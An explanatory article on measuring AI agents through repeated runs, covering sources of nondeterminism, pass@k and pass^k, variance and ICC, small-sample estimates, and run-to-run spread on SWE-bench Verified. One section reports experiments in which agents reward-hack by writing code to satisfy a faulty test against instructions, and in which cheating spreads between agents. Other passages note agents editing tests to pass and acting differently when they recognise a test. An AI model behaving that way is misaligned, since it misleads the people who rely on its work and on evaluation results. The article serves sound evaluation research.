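# Repeated runs of AI agents: when the spread of outcomes predicts real behaviour and when it calls for scrutiny

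## What repeated runs of an agent measure

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. It may search a code repository, edit a file or query a database, then use the result to choose its next step. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for telling success from failure. An agent given the same task twice often acts differently each time, and sometimes it succeeds once and fails once. Evaluators use the share of runs that end a certain way to estimate how likely the agent is to do the same for its users, and they treat disagreement among runs as a reason to look closer.

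If an agent succeeds in seven of ten runs of the same task, its success rate over those runs is 70%. People usually use that figure to make a broader claim. They may mean that the agent would succeed in about 70% of runs if the same test were repeated forever. That is a guess from a small sample, since an agent that truly succeeds half the time would still succeed in seven or more of ten runs about one time in six. Or they may mean that the agent has a 70% chance of completing a similar job for a customer. That is a much stronger claim, because the customer's job, wording and tools will differ from the test's.

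### Agents, runs and trajectories

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) counts each pairing of a model with a scaffold as a separate agent. The scaffold is the program around the model that assembles the prompts, carries out the tool calls and returns the results. A run, or rollout, is one attempt at a task, from the first prompt to the final outcome. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the model's text, its tool calls and the environment's replies, in order.

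The outcome of a run is separate from its trajectory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that ends by saying it has booked the flight. The agent succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

The per-task success probability, p, is the share of runs that would succeed if an agent repeated one task without limit under fixed conditions. An agent that succeeds in seven of ten runs has an estimated p of 0.7. The fixed conditions include the model, scaffold, settings, tools, time limits and grader, so p has to be estimated again if any of them changes.

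### Where the variation comes from

Chance enters first when the model writes. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature $T$ flattens the probability distribution over possible next tokens, and a low one sharpens it. A pseudo-random number then picks the token. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy customer-support agent with four possible next moves. At T = 1, the probabilities are 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking a clarifying question and 0.019 for denying the request. At T = 0.5, the probability of a lookup rises to 0.869.

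Each token the model samples becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next token's probabilities, so one different draw can shift every later probability. In a chat, this may change only the phrasing. But an agent's software runs some of the text as commands, and a different command returns a different result, which the model then works from.

Repeated runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding) and draws no random numbers. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the open model Qwen3-32B twice at temperature 0 on a bug in Django, a Python web framework, and got opposite outcomes. The two runs shared their first 93 tokens. At token 94, one went on to "search for the Paginator class" and the other to "check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and inserted the new method where it broke the syntax. The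 second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and fixed the bug.

The cause is that computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is computed as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is computed as 0.1. Errors like this can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied, but not when one is far ahead. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a case in which one answer had "know" ahead of "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, while another answer to the same question had "have" ahead by 0.01 percentage points.

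Researchers disagree about why the order of additions differs between identical requests. Yuan and colleagues point to the order in which parallel threads execute on the graphics chip. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* quotes and disputes that explanation, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gives identical results. It attributes the difference to server load instead. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch whose size varies with traffic, and the chip's routines add numbers in a different order at different batch sizes.

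Server load is the better supported explanation. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. When it used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. The experiments of Yuan and colleagues are consistent with this, since they varied batch size, chip type and number of chips rather than repeating one fixed set-up. These routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

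Setting the temperature to 0 mostly delays the point at which runs diverge. For DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, Bjarnason and colleagues found that it moved the median position of the first differing token from 5 to 56. It also lowered the model's success rate. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, the same model in the same scaffold solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature 0. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 to reduce variation may therefore be measuring the agent in a configuration that no user will encounter.

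Tools and surroundings vary as well. Web pages and database rows change, and services fail briefly. In *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), a second language model plays the customer, so the customer's side of the conversation also varies between runs. Researchers who want to isolate the variation that comes from the agent's own model hold the rest fixed. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. *ContractBench* (2026) added a virtual clock and set the temperature to 0, and 25 of its tasks then had essentially the same outcome in every run. Most of the remaining variation was in eight tasks where the agent had to act before something expired or while a service limited its requests.

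An agent can fail a task because it runs out of time or memory. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) stopped each query after 120 seconds and counted a timeout as a wrong answer, reasoning that real users would see it that way. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a statistics task on which some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages. Under a tight memory limit, the machine runs out of memory before the model has written any of its solution. Anthropic's engineers also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic, though they have not measured the effect.

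The last source of variation is the grader. Unit tests usually return the same verdict on the same work, but many benchmarks use a language model as judge, and a judge has the same sources of variation as an agent. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran two judges three times each over 100 fixed trajectories, and the verdict changed on 6 of them with one judge and 4 with the other. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) also separated repeat judgments from repeat runs and found spreads of similar size. It is hard to say how much of the total variation the grader contributes elsewhere. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which scores agents on how much they speed up programs, estimates the variance from re-judging at about a third of the variance between runs, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.07 to 3.30.

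### What a fixed seed holds constant

A seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. If the model, prompt, settings and arithmetic are also identical, the output will be identical, token for token. Hydari and Iqbal supply code that checks this using two copies of GPT-2, a small model, on an ordinary processor. A seed does not control rounding on a busy server, changes to a web page, or a provider's updates to its model.

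Researchers often cannot set a seed, and sometimes cannot control the temperature either. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards Both Miss* (2026), a study of removing patient identities from clinical notes, used models through an Amazon service that offers no seed parameter, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.8, also rejected the temperature setting. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, reported reasoning models that do not accept temperature 0. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) numbered their runs by seed, but their code never used the number. They add that no team using a hosted model can hold the seed constant.

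Estimating p, the agent's probability of success, requires runs that can differ, so the lack of perfect determinism matters less here. If runs were perfectly deterministic, ten runs with the same seed would all give the same result, and the measured success rate would be either 0% or 100%. Fixed seeds are still useful when an engineer needs to replay a failure.

Variation between runs was also a problem in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. Henderson and colleagues reported in 2018 that it made claimed improvements hard to interpret, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recount. In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues found comparisons based on a few runs so unreliable that interval estimates became the recommended practice. Each seed in those studies produced a differently trained network, whereas repeated runs of an agent use the same model weights and only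 the agent's behaviour varies.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Benchmarks use three related measures, each averaged over many tasks. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a user who can check several answers and keep a good one. Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it for work such as customer service, where every customer expects the right result.

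Suppose there are N tasks with m runs of each, and the agent succeeds in $c_i$ of the runs on task i. Then pass@1 is the average of $c_i/m$. The other two estimators count groups of runs. The binomial coefficient $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of different groups of k runs among the m. On task i, let $S_i$ be the share of those groups that hold only successes, and $F_i$ the share that hold only failures:

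$$S_i = \binom{c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}, \qquad F_i = \binom{m-c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

The estimate of pass^k is the average of $S_i$ over the N tasks, and the estimate of pass@k is 1 minus the average of $F_i$.

Ten runs contain 120 groups of three. If seven runs succeed, 35 of those groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 35/120, or 29%. One group contains only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 119/120, or 99%. Treating the observed 70% as the exact success rate gives 0.7³ = 34% for pass^3 and 1 − 0.3³ = 97% for pass@3. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this second method consistently underestimates pass@k, and by the same logic it overestimates pass^k. Counting groups gives the right answer on average, provided the runs are independent and there are at least k of them.

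A second, more harmful shortcut is to apply the formula for repeated success on one task to a benchmark average. Anthropic notes that an agent with a 75% success rate per attempt passes three attempts in a row about 42% of the time. This is correct for one task but not for a benchmark average, because success rates differ between tasks. For example, agent A always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B solves each task half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%.

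| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 50% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 50% | 97% |
| pass^5 | 50% | 3% |
| Variation within tasks | none | all of it |
| Variation between tasks | all of it | none |

Raising 50% to the fifth power gives the correct pass^5 for B but a figure 47 points too low for A. The last two rows show why by separating within-task variance, which is variation between runs of the same task, from between-task variance, which is variation in p from one task to another. Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting the intraclass correlation, the between-task share of total variance, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. One run per task cannot distinguish the two agents. On 100 tasks, A scores 50 every time and B averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5 points, so a single score of 50 could come from either agent.

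Real agents fall in between. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent built on the open model GLM-5.1 five times on each of 32 test points. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16, so its pass^5 was 47% and its pass@5 was 97%.

### Two claims about the spread

Bias is the distance between the average of many measurements and the true value, and variance is the scatter of the measurements around their average. Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of the scatter but not the bias. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark of reproducing research results, partly because the grader marked "96.12" wrong when the expected answer was "96.124991…". Repeating that test would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong score. After Anthropic fixed the grading and the tasks and used a less restrictive scaffold, the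 score was 95%.

A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Discrimination is how well a score ranks successes above failures. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If an agent solves 70% of tasks, a forecaster who gives every task a 70% chance of success is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5.

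The claim that frequencies across runs forecast real behaviour is mainly about calibration. If an agent does something in 10% of test runs, it should do it in about 10% of comparable cases in real use. Researchers can check this by comparing the two rates.

If a wide spread is a warning, tasks on which the runs disagree should turn out wrong more often than tasks on which they agree, a property called discrimination. Agent A fails half its tasks in every run, so the spread cannot flag those failures. Unanimous failure can also be suspicious. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many runs, the most likely explanation is a broken task.

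## When a frequency across runs is a probability of real behaviour

The frequency of an outcome in an agent's test runs will match its frequency in real use, within sampling error, if each real job is like one more run of the test. For this to hold, the test tasks must be a fair sample of real tasks, and the test environment must respond as the real one does. The developer must deploy the same agent it tested. The runs must be independent, the grader must be accurate and apply the same standard throughout, and the agent must act the same way whether or not it is in a test.

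### What the test must share with real use

Benchmark tasks are rarely a random sample of what users ask for. *RealSWE* (2026) replaced the problem statements of 381 coding tasks with requests like those a real user might type, and the success rate of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. The drop was 10.4 points for bug fixes and 5.5 for new features. *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real coding sessions, shows that these sessions also involve much more than writing patches. Only about 60% of the code that agents wrote in them ended up in users' commits. Tasks can also go out of date. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rescored their agents' work on a later year's data, the gains over the starting code were two thirds smaller.

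Many tests use a language model to play the customer, and real customers behave differently. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information up front and objected less when a conversation went wrong. Success rates measured with simulated users can be too low or too high. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users. On tasks where it had succeeded about 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Some of this gap may be chance, since tasks with unusually low or high scores in a few runs tend to score closer to the average when repeated. But the choice of simulator also matters, since swapping one for another moved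 success rates by up to 9 points in experiments summarised in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026).

Changing only the scaffold can greatly change a model's success rate. Bjarnason and colleagues found that Devstral-2, an open coding model, solved 63.5% of tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% of the same tasks in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how well 22 benchmarks rank agents, on a scale where 1 means that a ranking would hold up perfectly under new conditions. Rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs scored between 0.935 and 0.994. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.148 and 0.841, and adding infinitely many similar tasks would raise those scores by at most 0.097. The main problem was that evaluators had tried too few scaffolds. In one of the two datasets, they had tried only two or three on each of the nine benchmarks.

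Runs are independent when the result of one has no effect on the others, which is often not the case when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, so an honest agent would either fail it or report it. Agents working alone broke the rule 7% of the time. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

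A developer who tested these agents alone and multiplied 7% by the size of the team would get the wrong number of cheaters. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. No submission carried an "accepted" label. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of cheaters on the first problem rose to 30% within a few rounds. In separate teams of 256 with an empty record, 2 of 159 agents cheated. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time.

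The effect depended on the model and the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results show how cheating spreads but are weak evidence of how often it would start in deployed teams. To forecast that, a developer would have to run whole teams many times and count each team as one observation, because 12 networks of 256 agents are closer to 12 independent observations than to 3,072.

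Runs of a single agent can also affect one another if the agent remembers them. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents solved a second problem in the same conversation as the first. Of those that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Evaluators who want independent runs should start each one with a clean context.

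An inaccurate grader distorts the measured rate, especially when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of runs, and the grader catches every case but also flags 2% of the clean runs. The measured rate will be about 3%, three times the true rate, however many runs the evaluator makes. In Vaid's first experiment, 22% of the submissions that an automatic detector flagged as cheating were honest. After Vaid revised the detector, the figure fell below 1% in the next six experiments. Language models used as graders also have biases. The UK AI Security Institute cites studies in which these graders gave higher grades to models from their own family and sometimes preferred longer outputs.

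An agent that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, and its test frequency would then describe only how it behaves in tests. Even a small hint about the setting can change a rate a lot. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

### How precise a benchmark score can get

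Suppose these conditions hold, and an evaluator has drawn n tasks at random from a large population of possible tasks and run the agent T times on each. Let $Y_{it}$ be 1 if run t on task i succeeds and 0 if it fails. It equals the task's success probability $p_i$ plus a chance error $\varepsilon_{it}$ that averages zero. The benchmark score, $\hat\mu$, is the average over all the runs:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i + \frac{1}{nT}\sum_i\sum_t \varepsilon_{it}$$

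The first part varies with the choice of tasks. Its variance is $\sigma_b^2/n$, where $\sigma_b^2$ is the between-task variance. The second part varies with luck within each task. It averages nT independent errors, so its variance is $\sigma_w^2/(nT)$, where $\sigma_w^2$ is the average within-task variance. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

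*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the same decomposition for questions put to a language model. More runs per task shrink only the within-task term, while more tasks shrink both terms. A fixed total number of runs is therefore better spread over as many tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues work out a case with 400 runs and a between-task variance five times the within-task variance. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each.

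The within-task variance can be worked out from pass^k. On one task, the variance of a pass/fail result is $p_i(1-p_i)$, or $p_i - p_i^2$. The average of $p_i$ over tasks is pass^1, which is the same as pass@1. The average of $p_i^2$ is pass^2, because two independent runs both succeed with probability $p_i^2$. So

$$\sigma_w^2 = \text{pass}^1 - \text{pass}^2$$

where the superscripts are part of the names and not powers. The total variance of a single result on a randomly chosen task is $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the true average success rate. Subtracting $\sigma_w^2$ from it leaves $\sigma_b^2$. The two variances give the intraclass correlation (ICC):

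$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Take a benchmark of 500 tasks on which an agent averages 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points from one full run of the benchmark to the next, figures that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for one coding agent. The tasks stay the same between runs, so that spread comes entirely from within-task variance:

$$\sigma_w^2 = 500 \times 0.015^2 \approx 0.113$$

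The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or about 0.226. Between-task variance makes up about 0.113 of that, so the ICC is about 0.50. Pass^2 is 34.4% minus 11.3 points, or about 23%, compared with 12% if every task had the same success probability.

The uncertainty from the choice of tasks is $\sqrt{0.113/500}$, or about 1.5 points, and more runs do not reduce it. The table gives the standard error of the score for different numbers of runs, and the standard error an evaluator would get by wrongly treating every run as a separate task.

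| Runs per task | Standard error | If every run counted as a new task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 2 | 1.8 points | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 1.6 points | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 1.6 points | 0.7 points |
| No limit | 1.5 points | 0 |

The mistake in the last column is easy to make. Mustahsan and colleagues print the incorrect formula next to the correct one, although the intervals in their results match the correct one. Miller explicitly warns against the mistake.

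The ICC of 0.50 is a rough estimate because it relies on a standard deviation estimated from ten runs of the benchmark, which has a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 2.7 points. Computing pass^2 from the results on each task would give a much more precise ICC.

The leftover 1.5 points don't matter for a claim about these 500 tasks, but any claim about other tasks of the same kind should include them. The formula also assumes that tasks were drawn independently, and related tasks provide less information than the same number of independent ones. On DROP, a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. The formula doesn't account for the difference between benchmark tasks and real ones either. Hardy and colleagues point out that a score that generalises to new benchmark-like tasks may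 still not represent real use.

The ICC is easy to misread as a measure of consistency, because an agent whose runs disagree more often can still have the higher ICC. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools, Mustahsan and colleagues measured an ICC of 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.629 for GPT-5, both with web search. Their figures imply an average within-task variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so two runs of GPT-5 on the same question disagree about twice as often, although they conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent. GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of the questions correctly, so its runs agreed mostly because they failed. GPT-5's ICC is higher because its success rates differed much more from question to question.

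Measuring the ICC this way also takes many runs. With two runs per question, the estimate for GPT-4o was 0.428, well above the 0.304 from 64 runs. Chance makes the observed averages differ between questions even when the true success rates are equal, and those differences add to the measured between-task variance.

### Why a pass/fail spread adds nothing to the rate

When each run can only pass or fail, the success rate completely determines the variance across runs, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. A task with a 90% success rate has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and so does a task with a 10% success rate. The variance therefore adds no information to the success rate, and an evaluator who knows only the variance cannot tell whether the agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

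The variance of a pass/fail result is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, but the success rate may still be predictable. If the true rate is 50% and the conditions for a valid forecast hold, 1,000 real jobs will produce about 500 successes, and the count will fall between about 470 and 530 roughly 95% of the time. A company can therefore work out how many staff it needs to deal with the failures, even though it can't predict which jobs will fail.

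The spread can be a separate warning only if the evaluator records more than pass or fail, for example by giving partial credit. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reset the software to the same state before each run, and the scores on one task still ranged from 0 to 0.679. With partial credit, the average no longer determines the variance. An agent that scores 0.34 every time and one that alternates between 0 and 0.68 have the same average, but only the second sometimes achieves nothing.

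Failures can also differ in severity. Two agents may each mishandle 5% of refund requests, but if one leaves the request open and the other pays the wrong person, the second needs attention first. Passing runs can differ too. One may fix a bug while another edits the test so that it passes, and they can be told apart only by reading the trajectories.

An unexpected rate can also be a warning. Before each experiment, Vaid wrote down a range in which the result should fall. A result outside such a range needs an explanation, whether or not the runs agree. If an agent passed a task 95% of the time last month and passes it 60% of the time now, something has probably changed in the model, the tools or the grader.

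### Estimates from a few runs

An agent that succeeds in three runs out of three has an observed success rate of 100%, but that is a poor forecast. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior, a statement of how likely each possible rate was before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s successes in T runs, the expected success rate is then

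$$\frac{s+1}{T+2}$$

For three successes in three runs, this gives 4/5, or 80%. The 95% interval runs from about 40% to 99%.

The usual textbook interval, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/T}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, does badly here. When all the runs agree, the square root is zero, so the interval has no width and suggests complete certainty. Bowyer and colleagues simulated many small evaluations with known success rates. Even with 100 data points, the textbook 95% intervals were too narrow and contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The Bayesian intervals did better, as did the Wilson interval, which needs no prior.

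The same reasoning applies when a harmful behaviour never appears. If an agent misbehaved in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 independent runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 1%. A uniform prior gives almost the same bound. An agent that handles a million jobs could misbehave nearly 10,000 times and still be consistent with this result.

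That bound also depends on how the 300 runs were divided among tasks. Suppose the evaluator ran each of ten tasks 30 times, and each task either always or never triggers the behaviour. The 30 runs of a task then give the evaluator no more information than one run would. The evaluator has only ten observations, and the upper bound on the share of tasks that trigger the behaviour is about 24%.

A uniform prior ignores what the evaluator knows from other tasks. Partial pooling uses that knowledge by moving each task's observed rate towards the average of all the tasks:

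$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{observed rate} + (1-w) \times \text{average rate}, \qquad w = \frac{T}{T + (1-\mathrm{ICC})/\mathrm{ICC}}$$

The weight w on the task's own results grows with the number of runs and with the ICC. In the 500-task example, where the average is 34.4% and the ICC is 0.50, w is 3/4 after three runs. The estimate is then 84% for a task with three successes and 9% for one with three failures. If the ICC were 0.20, tasks would be more alike, a perfect record would more often be luck, and the estimate after three successes would be 63%.

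Pooling helps because luck contributes most to the most extreme results in a small sample, and the results on other tasks show how large its effect is likely to be. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) recommend hierarchical models, which pool in this way, for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, such a model gave the most stable estimates on an agent benchmark when data were scarce. Its estimate of the effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data than an estimate made by resampling whole groups of results.

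Pooling can also save money. *HSPR* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used the results of earlier agents to estimate a new agent's score on a full benchmark from 10% of its tasks. On three of four sets of coding tasks, this method had a lower average error than the others compared.

But pooling relies on the tasks being similar, and it can hide a task that is different. Chen and colleagues note that a new agent may get different results on two tasks that earlier agents handled identically. If an agent is dangerous on one unusual task, pooling will pull the estimate for that task towards the safer average. Evaluators should therefore look at severe failures one by one before averaging the results.

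### Forecasting behaviour in a new setting

Weather forecasters also run a model many times, from slightly different starting conditions, and use the spread of this ensemble of runs to judge how far off the forecast may be. This works only if the real weather behaves like one more member of the ensemble. With 50 members, the real temperature should fall outside the ensemble's range about 2 times in 51. If it falls outside much more often, the spread is too narrow. A fault that all the members share, such as a model that always produces too little rain, shifts every result in the same direction and does not show up in the spread. Repeated runs of an agent share a model, a test environment and a grader, so they can agree closely and still be a poor guide to real use.

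In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out mathematically how much anyone can predict about an idealised agent when the new setting differs from the test. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's decisions in the setting where it was observed, which they call grounding. Finally, they assume that observers can see the utility the agent is trying to maximise and know the exact probability of every outcome in the original setting.

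Suppose the new setting forces some condition z to hold. In the simplest case, each decision turns out either well or badly, and the agent has no other information about the situation. Observers can then be sure that the agent will prefer decision a to decision b only if

$$P_a(z, \text{good}) + P_b(z, \text{bad}) > 1$$

Here $P_a(z, \text{good})$ is the probability, in the original setting, that z holds and decision a turns out well, and $P_b(z, \text{bad})$ is the probability that z holds and b turns out badly. Neither can exceed the probability of z. So if the decision does not affect z, observers can rule something out only when z already held more than half the time.

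Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the original setting, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure. The AI is then used on patients who take a second drug that brings them all to that blood pressure. The two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2 for the claim that the AI will prefer treatment 1, and 0.2 and 0 for the claim that it will prefer treatment 0. Neither pair adds up to more than 1, so the observers can't rule out either treatment.

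They support this with two causal models that the AI might have, both of which fit the original data perfectly. In the first, treatment 1 would help 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 would help 20%. In the second, treatment 1 would help 40% and treatment 0 would help 80%. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0, but we couldn't tell the two apart from any number of runs in the original setting.

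If the agent learns that something has changed but nobody specifies how, its past behaviour rules out nothing it might do next. Observing the agent in several settings or having data on the new setting can narrow the possibilities, while loosening the assumptions widens them. Bellot and colleagues calculate a lower bound on how much better the AI considers treatment 1 than treatment 0, on a scale from −1 to 1. Only a positive bound would show that the AI must consider treatment 1 better. If the AI's beliefs about probabilities are exactly right, the bound is −0.4. If they can be off by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of distance, it falls to −0.55. If the AI is pursuing a goal with no known relation to the one the observers can see, it falls to −1, the bottom of the scale, and the observers know nothing about which treatment the AI considers better.

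These limits are worst-case because they allow for every causal model that fits the data, including very strange ones. A developer with good reason to exclude some of those models could predict more. The assumption that the agent always picks the best decision also only roughly describes language-model agents, which often act differently on the same task. But the limits apply even to observers who know the exact probabilities in the original setting, so a developer who wants to know how an agent will act in a new setting gains more from testing it in other settings than from repeating the same test.

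## How much benchmark scores change between identical runs

An agent that attempts the same 500 tasks twice will usually get scores that differ by a point or two. Papers on agents often present a gain of 2 or 3 points as progress, so the size and source of this variation matter. Studies measure it by repeating full runs, each of which attempts every task in the benchmark once.

### Ten full runs of SWE-bench Verified

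Bjarnason and colleagues ran the whole of SWE-bench Verified ten times with each of twelve set-ups, which produced 60,000 trajectories and 1.88 million tool calls. The set-ups combined three open models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further for coding agents, and Devstral-2 is a coding model about four times as large. The researchers wrote one scaffold, a minimal program called nano-agent, themselves so that no model could have trained on it. DeepSWE-preview's developers used the other scaffold, R2E-Gym, in training. Each model ran in both scaffolds at the temperature its developers suggest (0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2) and at temperature 0.

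The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up. For example, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 31.6% of the tasks in its worst full run and 37.0% in its best. This gap tends to widen as researchers add runs, because each run is another chance for an extreme score. The standard deviation, which the table gives in percentage points, doesn't have that problem.

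| Model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Bjarnason and colleagues report in their abstract standard deviations "exceeding 1.5 percentage points even at temperature 0". Three of the six set-ups at temperature 0 exceeded that figure, and the other three had standard deviations of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.0 percentage points.

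They also note that the variation never fell at temperature 0 and sometimes rose. The table shows the same pattern, but a standard deviation from ten runs is a rough estimate. Averaged over the six pairs, the variance at temperature 0 was about 1.5 times as large as at the higher temperature, and chance alone would produce a difference of that size about one time in six. The safer conclusion is that temperature 0 did not make the scores noticeably steadier.

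A standard deviation of 1.5 points is enough to make a comparison unreliable. Two equally good agents, given one full run each, will score more than 2 points apart about a third of the time.

### Luck on single tasks or a shared disturbance

The spread could come from luck on individual tasks or from something that affects a whole run, such as a slow server. The published figures for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym allow a check. It solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). The difference between the last two figures, 37.4%, is the share of tasks it solved in some of the five attempts but not all.

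For a task with success probability p, write u for p(1 − p). The chance of a mixed result in five independent runs is then

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5 = 5u(1-u)$$

Since u is at most 1/4, the right-hand side lies between 3.75u and 5u. The within-task variance is the average of u over the tasks, so it lies between 0.374/5 and 0.374/3.75, or between 0.075 and 0.100.

If luck on each task is independent of luck on the others, a score on 500 tasks should have a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points. The measured figure was 1.5, which is well within the error of an estimate from ten full runs. For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, which had a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, the same calculation gives 1.0 to 1.2 points, and the measured figure was 1.1. In these two set-ups, luck on individual tasks is enough to explain the variation, and there is no sign that anything shifted results on all the tasks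 together.

The calculation also puts the ICC of DeepSWE-preview between 0.56 and 0.67. The rougher estimate from the standard deviation alone was 0.50.

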